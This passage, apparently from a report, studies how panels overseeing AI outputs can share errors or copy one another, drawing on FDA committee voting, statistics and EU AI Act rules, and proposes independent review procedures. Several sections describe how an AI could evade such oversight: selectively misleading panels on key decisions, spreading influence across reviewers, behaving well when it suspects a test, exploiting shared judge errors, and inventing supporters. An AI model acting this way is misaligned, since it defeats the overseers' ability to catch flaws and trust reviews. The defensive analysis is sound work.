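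Modelling all the possible relationships between overseers at once does not work either. The combined verdicts of four overseers give 15 free frequencies, and a model that assumes independence has nine unknowns. Allowing each of the six pairs to be related in its own way, separately on flawed and sound outputs, adds 12 unknowns, and 15 frequencies cannot determine all 21. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) reports the same problem with veterinary tests, where the data no longer gave a unique answer.

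Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, examines what can be inferred from votes by logic alone. If Ana approves four of ten outputs and Ben approves seven, they disagree on at least three, so between them they have made at least three mistakes. An alarm can use this reasoning without assuming that the judges' errors are independent. In one example, two judges each compared 25 pairs of AI answers. Their totals alone showed that at least one judge was right less than about 46% of the time on one of the three possible verdicts.

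But the alarm depends on disagreement, so an AI that wins over the whole panel would never set it off. Two overseers who always agree may both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

### Why the record cannot settle the cause

Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, imagines someone who knows nothing about mirrors watching a person and their reflection move together. From the movements alone, the observer could not tell whether the image caused the person to move, the person caused the image to move, or something else moved them both. Similarly, when colleagues' verdicts match, the match alone does not show whether one colleague influenced another or something else led them to the same verdict.

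*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) gives a mathematical version, which Manski calls the reflection problem. Suppose each overseer's tendency to approve depends partly on the evidence and partly on how much the group as a whole tends to approve. If the evidence alone would raise approval by e percentage points, and each overseer also moves by a fraction b of the group's movement, the total rise is e / (1 − b). Now suppose everyone reads the same summary and approval rises by 10 points. The verdicts would be the same whether the summary moved everyone by 10 points with no social influence, or moved them by 5 points directly and a social influence of one half doubled the effect.

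Manski also shows that a researcher who doesn't already know whom people look to for guidance can't work it out from their behaviour. This seriously limits a company that doesn't know its reviewers consult Dev. Manski takes no position on how common social influence is, and the result doesn't rule out other kinds of evidence, such as assigning people to groups at random or asking them why they acted as they did. Economists have also measured social effects where people happened to end up in groups more or less at random.

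Knowing who voted first and who works with whom still may not be enough to show that one overseer influenced another. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, or they may have become friends because both enjoy taking risks. In the second case, restraining Joey would not stop Ian.

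Sociologists call the tendency to form ties with similar people homophily. On a panel, Ben may often choose to review with Ana because both care more about speed than about security. Her verdict on Monday then helps predict his on Tuesday, even if he never sees it, because both verdicts reflect the same attitude. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when such an attitude is unrecorded and affects both who people form ties with and how they behave, observational data cannot separate its effect from influence without strong assumptions.

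Shalizi and Thomas also show that testing for influence by comparing how well two people's past choices predict each other's can fail. Suppose Ben reads Ana's comments but she never reads his, and her past verdicts predict his better than his predict hers. This could happen even if Ana had no influence on Ben. Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody. It can arise when the people whom others follow differ systematically from their followers.

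Recording the relevant attitude would solve the problem, but an organisation has to know which attitude that is. Among the AI judges that Hossain and colleagues studied, differences in model family, prompt style and training did not fully explain which judges shared errors. The relevant differences between people are probably at least as hard to list.

An error that all the overseers share is even harder to find. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone cannot identify it. Suppose three judges give an output 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. Its true quality may be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or 5, with errors of +2, +3 and +4. For any set of scores, lowering the assumed quality of the output and raising every judge's assumed error by the same amount leaves the scores and the disagreement between judges unchanged.

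The proof applies when the shared error can take any form. Extra assumptions or an outside measure of quality, such as a planted flaw or an independent test, can rule out some possibilities. But errors in the outside measure can look like errors shared by the overseers. If five of the 200 planted flaws were harmless, careful overseers would approve all five, and the record would show five joint misses. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact automatic check and a judge from outside the panel.

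### Changing who sees what

An organisation can learn much more by deliberately varying what overseers see. In the earlier example, the verdicts were the same whether a tenth of the flaws were hard or the AI attached a misleading summary to a tenth of the flawed outputs. Suppose the organisation withholds the AI's summary from Chloe on randomly chosen outputs. If the flaws are hard, the three overseers will still jointly miss 10.7 in 200 on those outputs. If the summaries cause the misses, Chloe will miss only 13.3% of the affected flaws, and joint misses will fall to about 2.1 in 200.

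Each change tests a different explanation. Hiding earlier verdicts on a random sample of outputs tests whether overseers copy those verdicts. Assigning reviewers at random prevents like-minded people, or the AI, from choosing the panel. As with remedies, a test for one route of influence can miss the others.

Bhadra and Schweinberger review tests for such experiments that rely on the random assignment rather than a model of how people influence one another. Suppose overseers agree more often on outputs where they could see earlier verdicts. The analyst reshuffles the labels "visible" and "hidden" among the outputs thousands of times, using the same random procedure as the original assignment. If the reshuffled labels rarely produce a gap in agreement as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the real gap.

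Random assignment is important because overseers probably talk most about difficult cases. Without it, comparing the cases they discussed with those they didn't would confuse the effect of discussion with the effect of difficulty.

### The US drug advisory committees

The best evidence from real expert panels comes from a change, which was not randomised, in the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When the FDA faces a difficult decision about a drug or medical device, it may ask a committee of outside experts for non-binding advice. The members usually spend a day hearing and discussing evidence, then vote on questions such as whether the product is safe.

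Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of the change, describes how the chair picked one member to announce and explain a vote before the others followed. Members could find going first uncomfortable. When a chair asked a Dr Katona to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the doctor replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

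On 1 August 2007 the FDA's committees switched to simultaneous voting, because the agency was worried that early votes were influencing later ones. Members now vote by pressing electronic buttons, and they reveal and explain their votes only after voting has closed. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 1,091 questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the switch, and 26% afterwards.

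Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 individual votes on 813 questions and found a similar fall, from 48% to 29%. They also compared each member's vote with that of the previous member in the seating order. Members voting simultaneously could not be influenced by their neighbour's vote, so how often their votes matched provides a baseline. After adjusting for the type of question and member, votes matched the preceding one 6.3 percentage points more often when members voted in turn.

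Newham and Midjord built a model to estimate how many votes this influence changed. In the model, each member has some private evidence about the right answer, and some members rely only on that evidence while others also consider earlier votes. The researchers used the simultaneous votes to help estimate how accurate and how cautious members are when they cannot see one another's choices. They then used the exact order of yes and no votes in the older meetings to estimate how many members were responding to their colleagues.

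By this estimate, about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way. Only about 9% of the sequential votes differed from what the member would otherwise have chosen, because earlier votes often agreed with the member's own view or were too evenly split to outweigh it. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55% compared with 38%).

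The model reproduces the fall in unanimity fairly well. In simulations where the right answer was 80% likely to be yes before anyone looked at the evidence, 43% of sequential votes were unanimous, compared with 29% of simultaneous ones. An earlier version of the analysis, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), estimated that 46% of members considered earlier votes and that 17% of those members changed their own vote as a result, or about 8% of votes. This is close to the later estimate, but the two are not independent because they rely on largely the same votes and the same kind of model.

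The 9% estimate depends on the model, because nobody observed what members would have done otherwise. All the committees switched to simultaneous voting on the same day, leaving no comparison group, so other changes around 2007 may have contributed to the fall in unanimity. Members also discussed each product differently once they knew they would vote simultaneously, and that may explain more of the fall than the end of vote copying does. Still, the rule change made the record far more informative, because with sequential votes alone, Newham and Midjord would have found it much harder to separate influence from evidence that pointed everyone the same way.

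### How many panels an experiment needs

A randomised version would avoid the missing comparison group. On each question, chance would decide whether the panel votes in turn or simultaneously. A common standard is to run enough panels to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If p and q are the two unanimity rates, the number of panels needed in each group is approximately

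7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The experiment needs about 96 panels in each group to detect a difference as large as 45% against 26%, and about 1,970 in each to detect 30% against 26%. The number rises so quickly because it is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

The FDA committees in the study held about 31 meetings a year. Using one question from each meeting, it would take about six years to detect the larger effect and about 126 years to detect the smaller one. A software company whose teams review 300 AI-written changes a day could collect the sample needed for the smaller effect in two weeks. Randomised tests are therefore practical for routine review, but a safety board that meets monthly could detect only very large effects.

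### Rare manipulation and an AI that adapts

An AI that manipulates only the decisions most important to its goals is much harder to detect. Suppose 26% of panels are normally unanimous, and an AI makes one panel in a hundred unanimous by misleading every member. The overall rate rises to only 26.7%. Detecting that difference would take about 56,000 panels in each group, even if the comparison group were free of manipulation.

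Careful audits of individual outputs may work better than statistics in such cases. If an AI has manipulated the approval of one output in a hundred, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those outputs. If it has manipulated one in a thousand, the sample would have to be about 3,000 for the same chance. The auditors would still have to recognise the manipulation, without relying on the summaries that misled the panel.

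Planted flaws are also less useful against a selective AI, which may have no reason to defend a flaw that somebody else inserted. They show how easily overseers miss a flaw together, but a panel could catch all 200 and still approve the one output for which the AI prepared a misleading case.

An AI can also spread its influence across overseers so that none of them stands out. Suppose it needs two votes out of three, and it persuades two randomly chosen overseers to approve 5% of flawed outputs. The share of flawed outputs that the panel approves rises from 10.4% to 14.9%. But each overseer's miss rate rises only from 20% to 22.7%, and the number of flaws that all three miss rises from 1.6 to 3.5 in 200. Both changes are easy to mistake for chance or the effect of a few hard items. The monitor should therefore also track how often the panel's decision is wrong, because that is what the AI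 is trying to change.

An AI may find a panel's shared weaknesses without any plan to deceive, by trying many outputs and keeping the one that scores best. Afrin and Shihab calculate how much this can inflate the winning score. Leaving aside any constant bias, if the panel's average error typically varies by one point, the expected overstatement is at most 2.1 points when the AI chooses among ten outputs and 3.7 points among a thousand. Disagreement between judges may not reveal this, because the search can favour errors they share.

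These limits assume that the panel's errors on new outputs stay within the same range even after the AI has learned from earlier verdicts. An AI that shifts towards outputs its overseers tend to misjudge breaks that assumption, so an organisation will need new tests with flaws the AI has not seen.

Random changes to who sees what are harder for the AI to adapt to, as long as it can't tell which version of the review it is facing. If it answers reviewers' questions, it may be able to guess. A reviewer who asks what a colleague thought of the output has probably not seen that colleague's verdict, so the AI could save its manipulation for reviews where the verdicts are visible. The experiment would then show that visible verdicts lead to worse decisions, but not that the AI was choosing when to exploit them. If the AI instead behaved well whenever it suspected a test, neither group of reviews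 would show signs of manipulation, and the experiment would provide little evidence about reviews in which it didn't suspect one.

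## Review procedures that keep judgments independent

An organisation can find out whether overseers copy one another by hiding earlier verdicts on a random sample of outputs. Hiding them on every output prevents copying, but overseers who never discuss their verdicts also miss information their colleagues could have given them. The organisation therefore has to decide what to hide, from whom and for how long.

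### A written verdict before any discussion

The simplest procedure is for each reviewer to record a verdict, with reasons, before learning anyone else's. No cascade can form among these first verdicts, and an AI that has persuaded one reviewer has gained only that reviewer's verdict.

Overseers who submit their verdicts without seeing each other's can still be influenced by the same source, such as a misleading summary or a colleague's opinion. It helps if they look at the output before reading the AI's account of it, and note whom they consulted.

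The main drawback is the labour, because everyone has to read the output properly and the panel has to wait for its slowest reader. Writing may also harden opinions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested ways of preparing people to discuss public policy. Participants who spent seven minutes writing about their own view and how an opponent might reason took slightly more extreme positions afterwards than participants who watched an unrelated video. However, the ICML reviewers still moved towards one another after writing full reviews.

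### Simultaneous and secret votes

The final vote needs protection too, because late voters can follow early ones even after a long discussion. This was the FDA's main reason for making its advisory committees vote simultaneously. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, describe a second reason, which is that members used to comment as they voted, and a comment could change how later members understood the question. On an AI panel, early voters could be answering "is this model safe to release?" while later ones answer "is it safe to release if we monitor it?"

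A secret ballot goes further by letting Ben reject an output without his manager or the AI learning that he did, which removes much of the social risk of objecting. Urfalino and Costa, citing the economist Thomas Schelling, note that secrecy has to be compulsory. If Ben is allowed to reveal his vote, anyone pressuring him can demand to see it. On a small panel, the organisation would also have to keep the tally secret, since a count of three to nil reveals everyone's vote.

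But secret voting also protects people who vote for bad reasons. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought votes should normally be open, so that public opinion would hold voters to their duty, and secret only where openness would expose them to pressure from particular interests. The FDA's critics worried about advisory committee members with financial ties to drug companies, yet Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a secret ballot.

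A panel overseeing an AI could hide individual votes from colleagues and from the AI but show them to an auditor. This would make it harder for the AI to learn what each overseer tends to accept, and the auditor could still test whether the overseers' errors are correlated.

### Who reviews, what they hear and who else speaks

Random assignment stops an AI from choosing its reviewers. Suppose a company has 30 reviewers, and six of them would approve a particular flawed change while the rest would reject it. An AI that picks a panel of three can choose all three from those six. A randomly drawn panel includes at least two of them, enough for a majority, only 9.4% of the time.

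Random assignment can waste expertise. If five of the 30 reviewers understand cryptography, a random panel of three includes none of them 57% of the time. The company could draw one member from the five specialists and two from everyone else, but the AI would then know that one member is among just five people. Neither method affects what happens once the panel has formed.

A shared log of everything the AI told each overseer addresses selective disclosure. If the AI tells Ben and Chloe about a security weakness but hides it from Ana, she can find it in the log. Overseers should not read the log until they have all given their first verdicts, because Ana's questions to the AI may reveal her opinion to the others. The log also adds to their reading. If the AI sends each of five overseers 20 different pages, each has to read 100 pages instead of 20. The log cannot expose a misleading message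 that the AI sent to everyone, or a claim that reached overseers through colleagues outside the panel.

Verifying identities guards against invented supporters like the ones Mythos 5 created during AISI's test. It does not show whether real people formed their opinions separately, and it may silence someone with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a fault in her own company's system. A panel can mostly avoid the second problem by accepting evidence from anyone but counting endorsements only from people it has identified. For AI reviewers, identification means recording which model and instructions each one runs on, so that five copies of one model are not counted as five independent opinions.

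### What a panel gains by talking

It would be a mistake for an organisation to keep its overseers apart and just count their votes, because independence is not all that matters. The best evidence for this comes from the FDA committees.

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) uses transcripts of the committees' meetings from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how members learn. In their model, each passage of testimony shifts the odds that a product is safe and effective, and members keep asking questions until enough of them want to stop. The estimates imply that a committee starting from even odds typically needs about 11 passages for cancer drugs, and about 27 for medical devices, to reach odds of nine to one in favour of the right answer.

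When simulated committees had almost no time for questions, the chance of a correct recommendation fell by more than 10 percentage points in eight of the 15, even though members receive the research before the meeting. Halving the time generally did harm as well.

"Deliberation" in this study means questioning the FDA staff and company representatives who present the evidence. Members in the model have no private information to share, so the result is little evidence about the value of talking to one another. The researchers did not check recommendations against what later happened to the drugs. They calculated accuracy within the model, using an algorithm that learned from members' explanations of their votes which testimony counted in a product's favour. A presenter who was persuasive but wrong could therefore look informative. The model also assumes that answers are noisy but not tailored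 to the listener, which is risky when an AI is answering questions about its own work.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* comes closer to measuring the value of discussion among members. It argues that people who vote in turn have less reason to ask for their colleagues' views beforehand, because they expect to learn them during the vote anyway. After the committees began voting simultaneously, the share of questions directed at other voting members rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Members also became more equal in how long they spoke and how confident they sounded. Discussions covered more subjects, as measured by how widely the words in each transcript differed in meaning. The study estimates that these broader discussions account for about half of the fall in unanimous votes.

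The recommendations seem to have improved too. The table covers drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA then approved.

| Later outcome | Members voted in turn | Members voted simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn over safety or efficacy | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Given a first boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after it, so greater caution does not explain the change. Newer drugs have had less time to show problems. The fall in boxed warnings remained when the researchers allowed for this, but the fall in withdrawals was not statistically significant. Other changes at the FDA could also have contributed, as with the fall in unanimity. The researchers advise committees to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments" until everyone has voted.

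### Protecting the person who objects

In Asch's experiments, a single ally made people far less likely to give in, so a panel benefits when its first objector feels able to speak. The FDA committees give objectors some protection. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that in 14 of the 15 committees, questioning continued until every member was ready to stop. A lone doubter could therefore insist on an answer, but could not block a drug because a simple majority decided the vote. Continuing the questioning in this way fits the FDA's guidance that chairs should make sure members hear any concern that could affect their votes before voting.

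When the researchers simulated letting a majority end the questions, accuracy usually fell, but only slightly, because members of the same committee wanted similar things. Preventing a majority from ending the questions might matter more on a panel where one person cares about safety and the others care about a deadline.

The right to prolong a discussion slows decisions and can backfire. If a faulty tool keeps running until the panel decides, an AI that has persuaded one member benefits from each day of delay. The panel could instead keep an objection open until somebody answers it in writing, then vote even if the objector is still unsatisfied.

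Some panels may prefer to appoint a member to argue against each output. Her colleagues have little reason to resent her for objecting, because that is her job. But since she would object to any output, the fact that she objects is no evidence of a flaw. Her colleagues should judge only her arguments, though they may get into the habit of ignoring them. Rotating the role reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

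### Judge alone, discuss, then judge again

Whether discussion helps a panel depends on who persuades whom. In the earlier example, three reviewers each independently catch 80% of flaws, so without discussion their majority catches 89.6%. Exactly one reviewer notices a given flaw 9.6% of the time, and discussion helps if that reviewer convinces a colleague. Exactly two notice it 38.4% of the time, and discussion does harm if the third talks one of them out of it.

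| | Pair gives way 5% of the time | Pair gives way 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lone observer persuades 75% of the time | 94.9% caught | 87.2% caught |
| Lone observer persuades 25% of the time | 90.1% caught | 82.4% caught |

Discussion helps only if a reviewer who alone notices a flaw persuades the other two more than four times as often as a pair who notice one give way to the third, because pairs are four times as common. This is more likely for flaws that anyone can demonstrate than for broad judgments about safety. An AI that takes part in the discussion can also affect the outcome, for instance by giving Chloe a fluent reply to whatever Ana and Ben have noticed.

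A sensible order is for overseers to record a verdict alone, discuss the output with the AI's log open, and then all vote again at the same time. The first verdicts preserve each person's own evidence, and the discussion lets them share it. The second vote lets them use what they learned without following whoever votes first.

The organisation should keep the verdicts from both before and after discussion. If two of three overseers reject an output at first and all three later approve it, an auditor can look up what changed their minds, such as a new test result or a remark about the release date. Comparing the two rounds on planted flaws would also show whether discussion helps this panel.

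No study described here has tested the whole sequence against its alternatives. The FDA committees take no private vote before their discussion, and every ICML reviewer wrote a review first, so the conference had no comparison group. The sequence also takes a lot of time. A busy team could discuss only the outputs on which overseers disagreed in the first vote. If each overseer also wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs, the team would still have to discuss 27% of the sound ones. It would also need to discuss a random sample of the outputs that received a unanimous vote, since a mistake that everyone shares never causes a split.

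### What "separately" means in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires at least two people to check a remote biometric match separately before an organisation acts on it. Under Article 14(5), in the European Commission's text, each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Because each must confirm the match, any one of them can block action.

The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Those are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

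The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and its text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change Article 14 itself.

The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, which could greatly affect how many errors get through. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. Both would confirm 1% of false matches if they judged independently, but 5.5% if the second copied the first's answer half the time and judged independently otherwise.

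One of the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Recital 73*, suggests a loose reading. Under it, the two people may belong to the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. It may be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks automatically. An operator could therefore confirm a match and ask a colleague to click the same button, and the logs would show two checks even if the colleague had deferred to the operator.

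The note allows this leniency to avoid unnecessary burdens and delays, and a strict rule would cause real problems at, say, a busy stadium entrance. But hiding the first answer from the second checker takes very little effort. An organisation could also show each checker the images before the system's score, and mix in matches it knows to be false. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine, but it includes no similar requirement about relying on each other.

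Enforcement will be difficult too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests do not easily cover effective human oversight. A regulator with a checklist can confirm that a log contains two names, but would need to know what each person saw and how often both missed the same planted errors to tell whether the second check added anything.

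### AI that helps the group

Several research teams have tried using AI to improve group discussion. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 five-person groups ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each member had only some of the facts, which made one city look best, but the full set favoured another. In some groups, a person or the language model GPT-4o facilitated the discussion without knowing any of the facts.

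The AI facilitator led groups to mention 2.9 more of the 30 facts, on average, than groups with no facilitator. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 39% of those without one. But sharing more did not lead to better choices, as 23% of the groups with the AI facilitator picked the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be chance. If the groups with the AI facilitator had simply added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have picked the best city. Their choices seem to have depended more on facts about the city they had favoured from the start.

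By contrast, an AI facilitator in the job-candidate experiment greatly increased the share of groups that agreed on the best candidate. The studies used different tasks and group sizes, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Still, a panel shouldn't assume that its members will give a fact proper weight once someone has raised it.

Li and colleagues tested ways to prepare 1,173 people to discuss a contested US policy in groups of three. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and the other side's view, while others watched a video. About 62% of the chatbot groups had a better discussion than the median video group. Writing alone beforehand gave no clear improvement.

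The researchers measured the quality of argument, not whether anyone reached the right answer. The same model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, though checks by people and by another model largely agreed with its scores. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that reflection would help a panel that already agrees on a flawed output, even though such a panel might need help most.

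An AI can also supply arguments that a group has missed. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which groups discussed whether healthcare should use AI. Three times in ten minutes, a bot compared the chat with a list of arguments, picked a missing one at random and posted it. When the bot appeared as a moderator, groups raised about 8% to 13% more distinct arguments than groups without it, whether or not it was labelled as an AI. That was an increase of one to two arguments per group. Because the bot had supplied three, the increase may mostly have come from people responding to it.

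This bot could take either side, whereas a devil's advocate would argue against whatever the group favoured. The single dissenting AI in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment did the latter, and it reduced the pressure to conform. In Vuk and colleagues' second experiment, participants in most of the groups with a bot felt that the discussion represented people's views less well. Review panel members who felt that way might start ignoring the bot.

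All these aids talk to every member of the group, so an AI could influence the whole panel through any of them. Alsobay's model addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. A model with a stake in the decision would therefore have many chances to choose who speaks. In Li's experiment, 30% of people changed their rating of the policy after talking to the chatbot, compared with 17% after watching the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved about as far in every condition and in no distinctive direction. The researchers therefore saw no sign of systematic steering, but they had told the chatbot to be neutral.

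An aid for a panel should therefore not run on the model whose work the panel is judging, and its messages should be recorded in the shared log. Vuk's design adds another useful safeguard in that people wrote the list of arguments and the selection among the missing ones was random. The organisation could also leave the aid out of some randomly chosen reviews and compare the decisions made with and without it.

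### When each reviewer relies on the others

Adding a reviewer may make the others less careful. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when a group shares the work. Alsobay and colleagues list it as one reason group members don't share facts. In 61% of their groups without a facilitator, at least one of the five members contributed no new fact, although in some cases others may have already mentioned the facts that member had.

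An overseer can have a rational motive for slacking. Suppose any one reviewer can block an output, and a careful reader catches 80% of flaws. If Ana reviews alone, her care matters for every flaw. If Ben also reads carefully, it matters only for the 20% he would miss. If Chloe does too, it matters only for the 4% that both would miss. If Ana cares only about the outcome, having two careful colleagues removes nearly all of her reason to read closely.

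The effect of less careful review depends on how the reviewers' judgments are combined. If either of two reviewers can block an output, each one's detection rate can fall from 80% to 55% before the pair does worse than one careful reviewer. With three reviewers and majority rule, the rate only has to fall to 71%. A company that goes from one reviewer to three and uses majority rule could therefore triple its review costs without catching more bad outputs.

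In a mammogram study, Wolf and colleagues caught more cancers when they combined radiologists' separate readings, but the gain may be smaller in a clinic where the first reader knows a second will follow.

Recording verdicts before discussion makes loafing easier to detect, because each person's score on planted flaws then reflects only her own work. An organisation can also avoid telling reviewers how many others will read the same output, or give each reviewer a separate job, with Ana responsible for security, Ben for privacy and Chloe for cost. Suppose a separate job raises each person's detection rate in her own area from 60% to 90%. One dedicated reviewer then does much better than three distracted reviewers deciding by majority vote, who catch 65% of flaws, but slightly worse than the same three if each has a veto, which raises their rate to 94%. But dividing the work also means that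 an AI hiding a security flaw needs to mislead only Ana.
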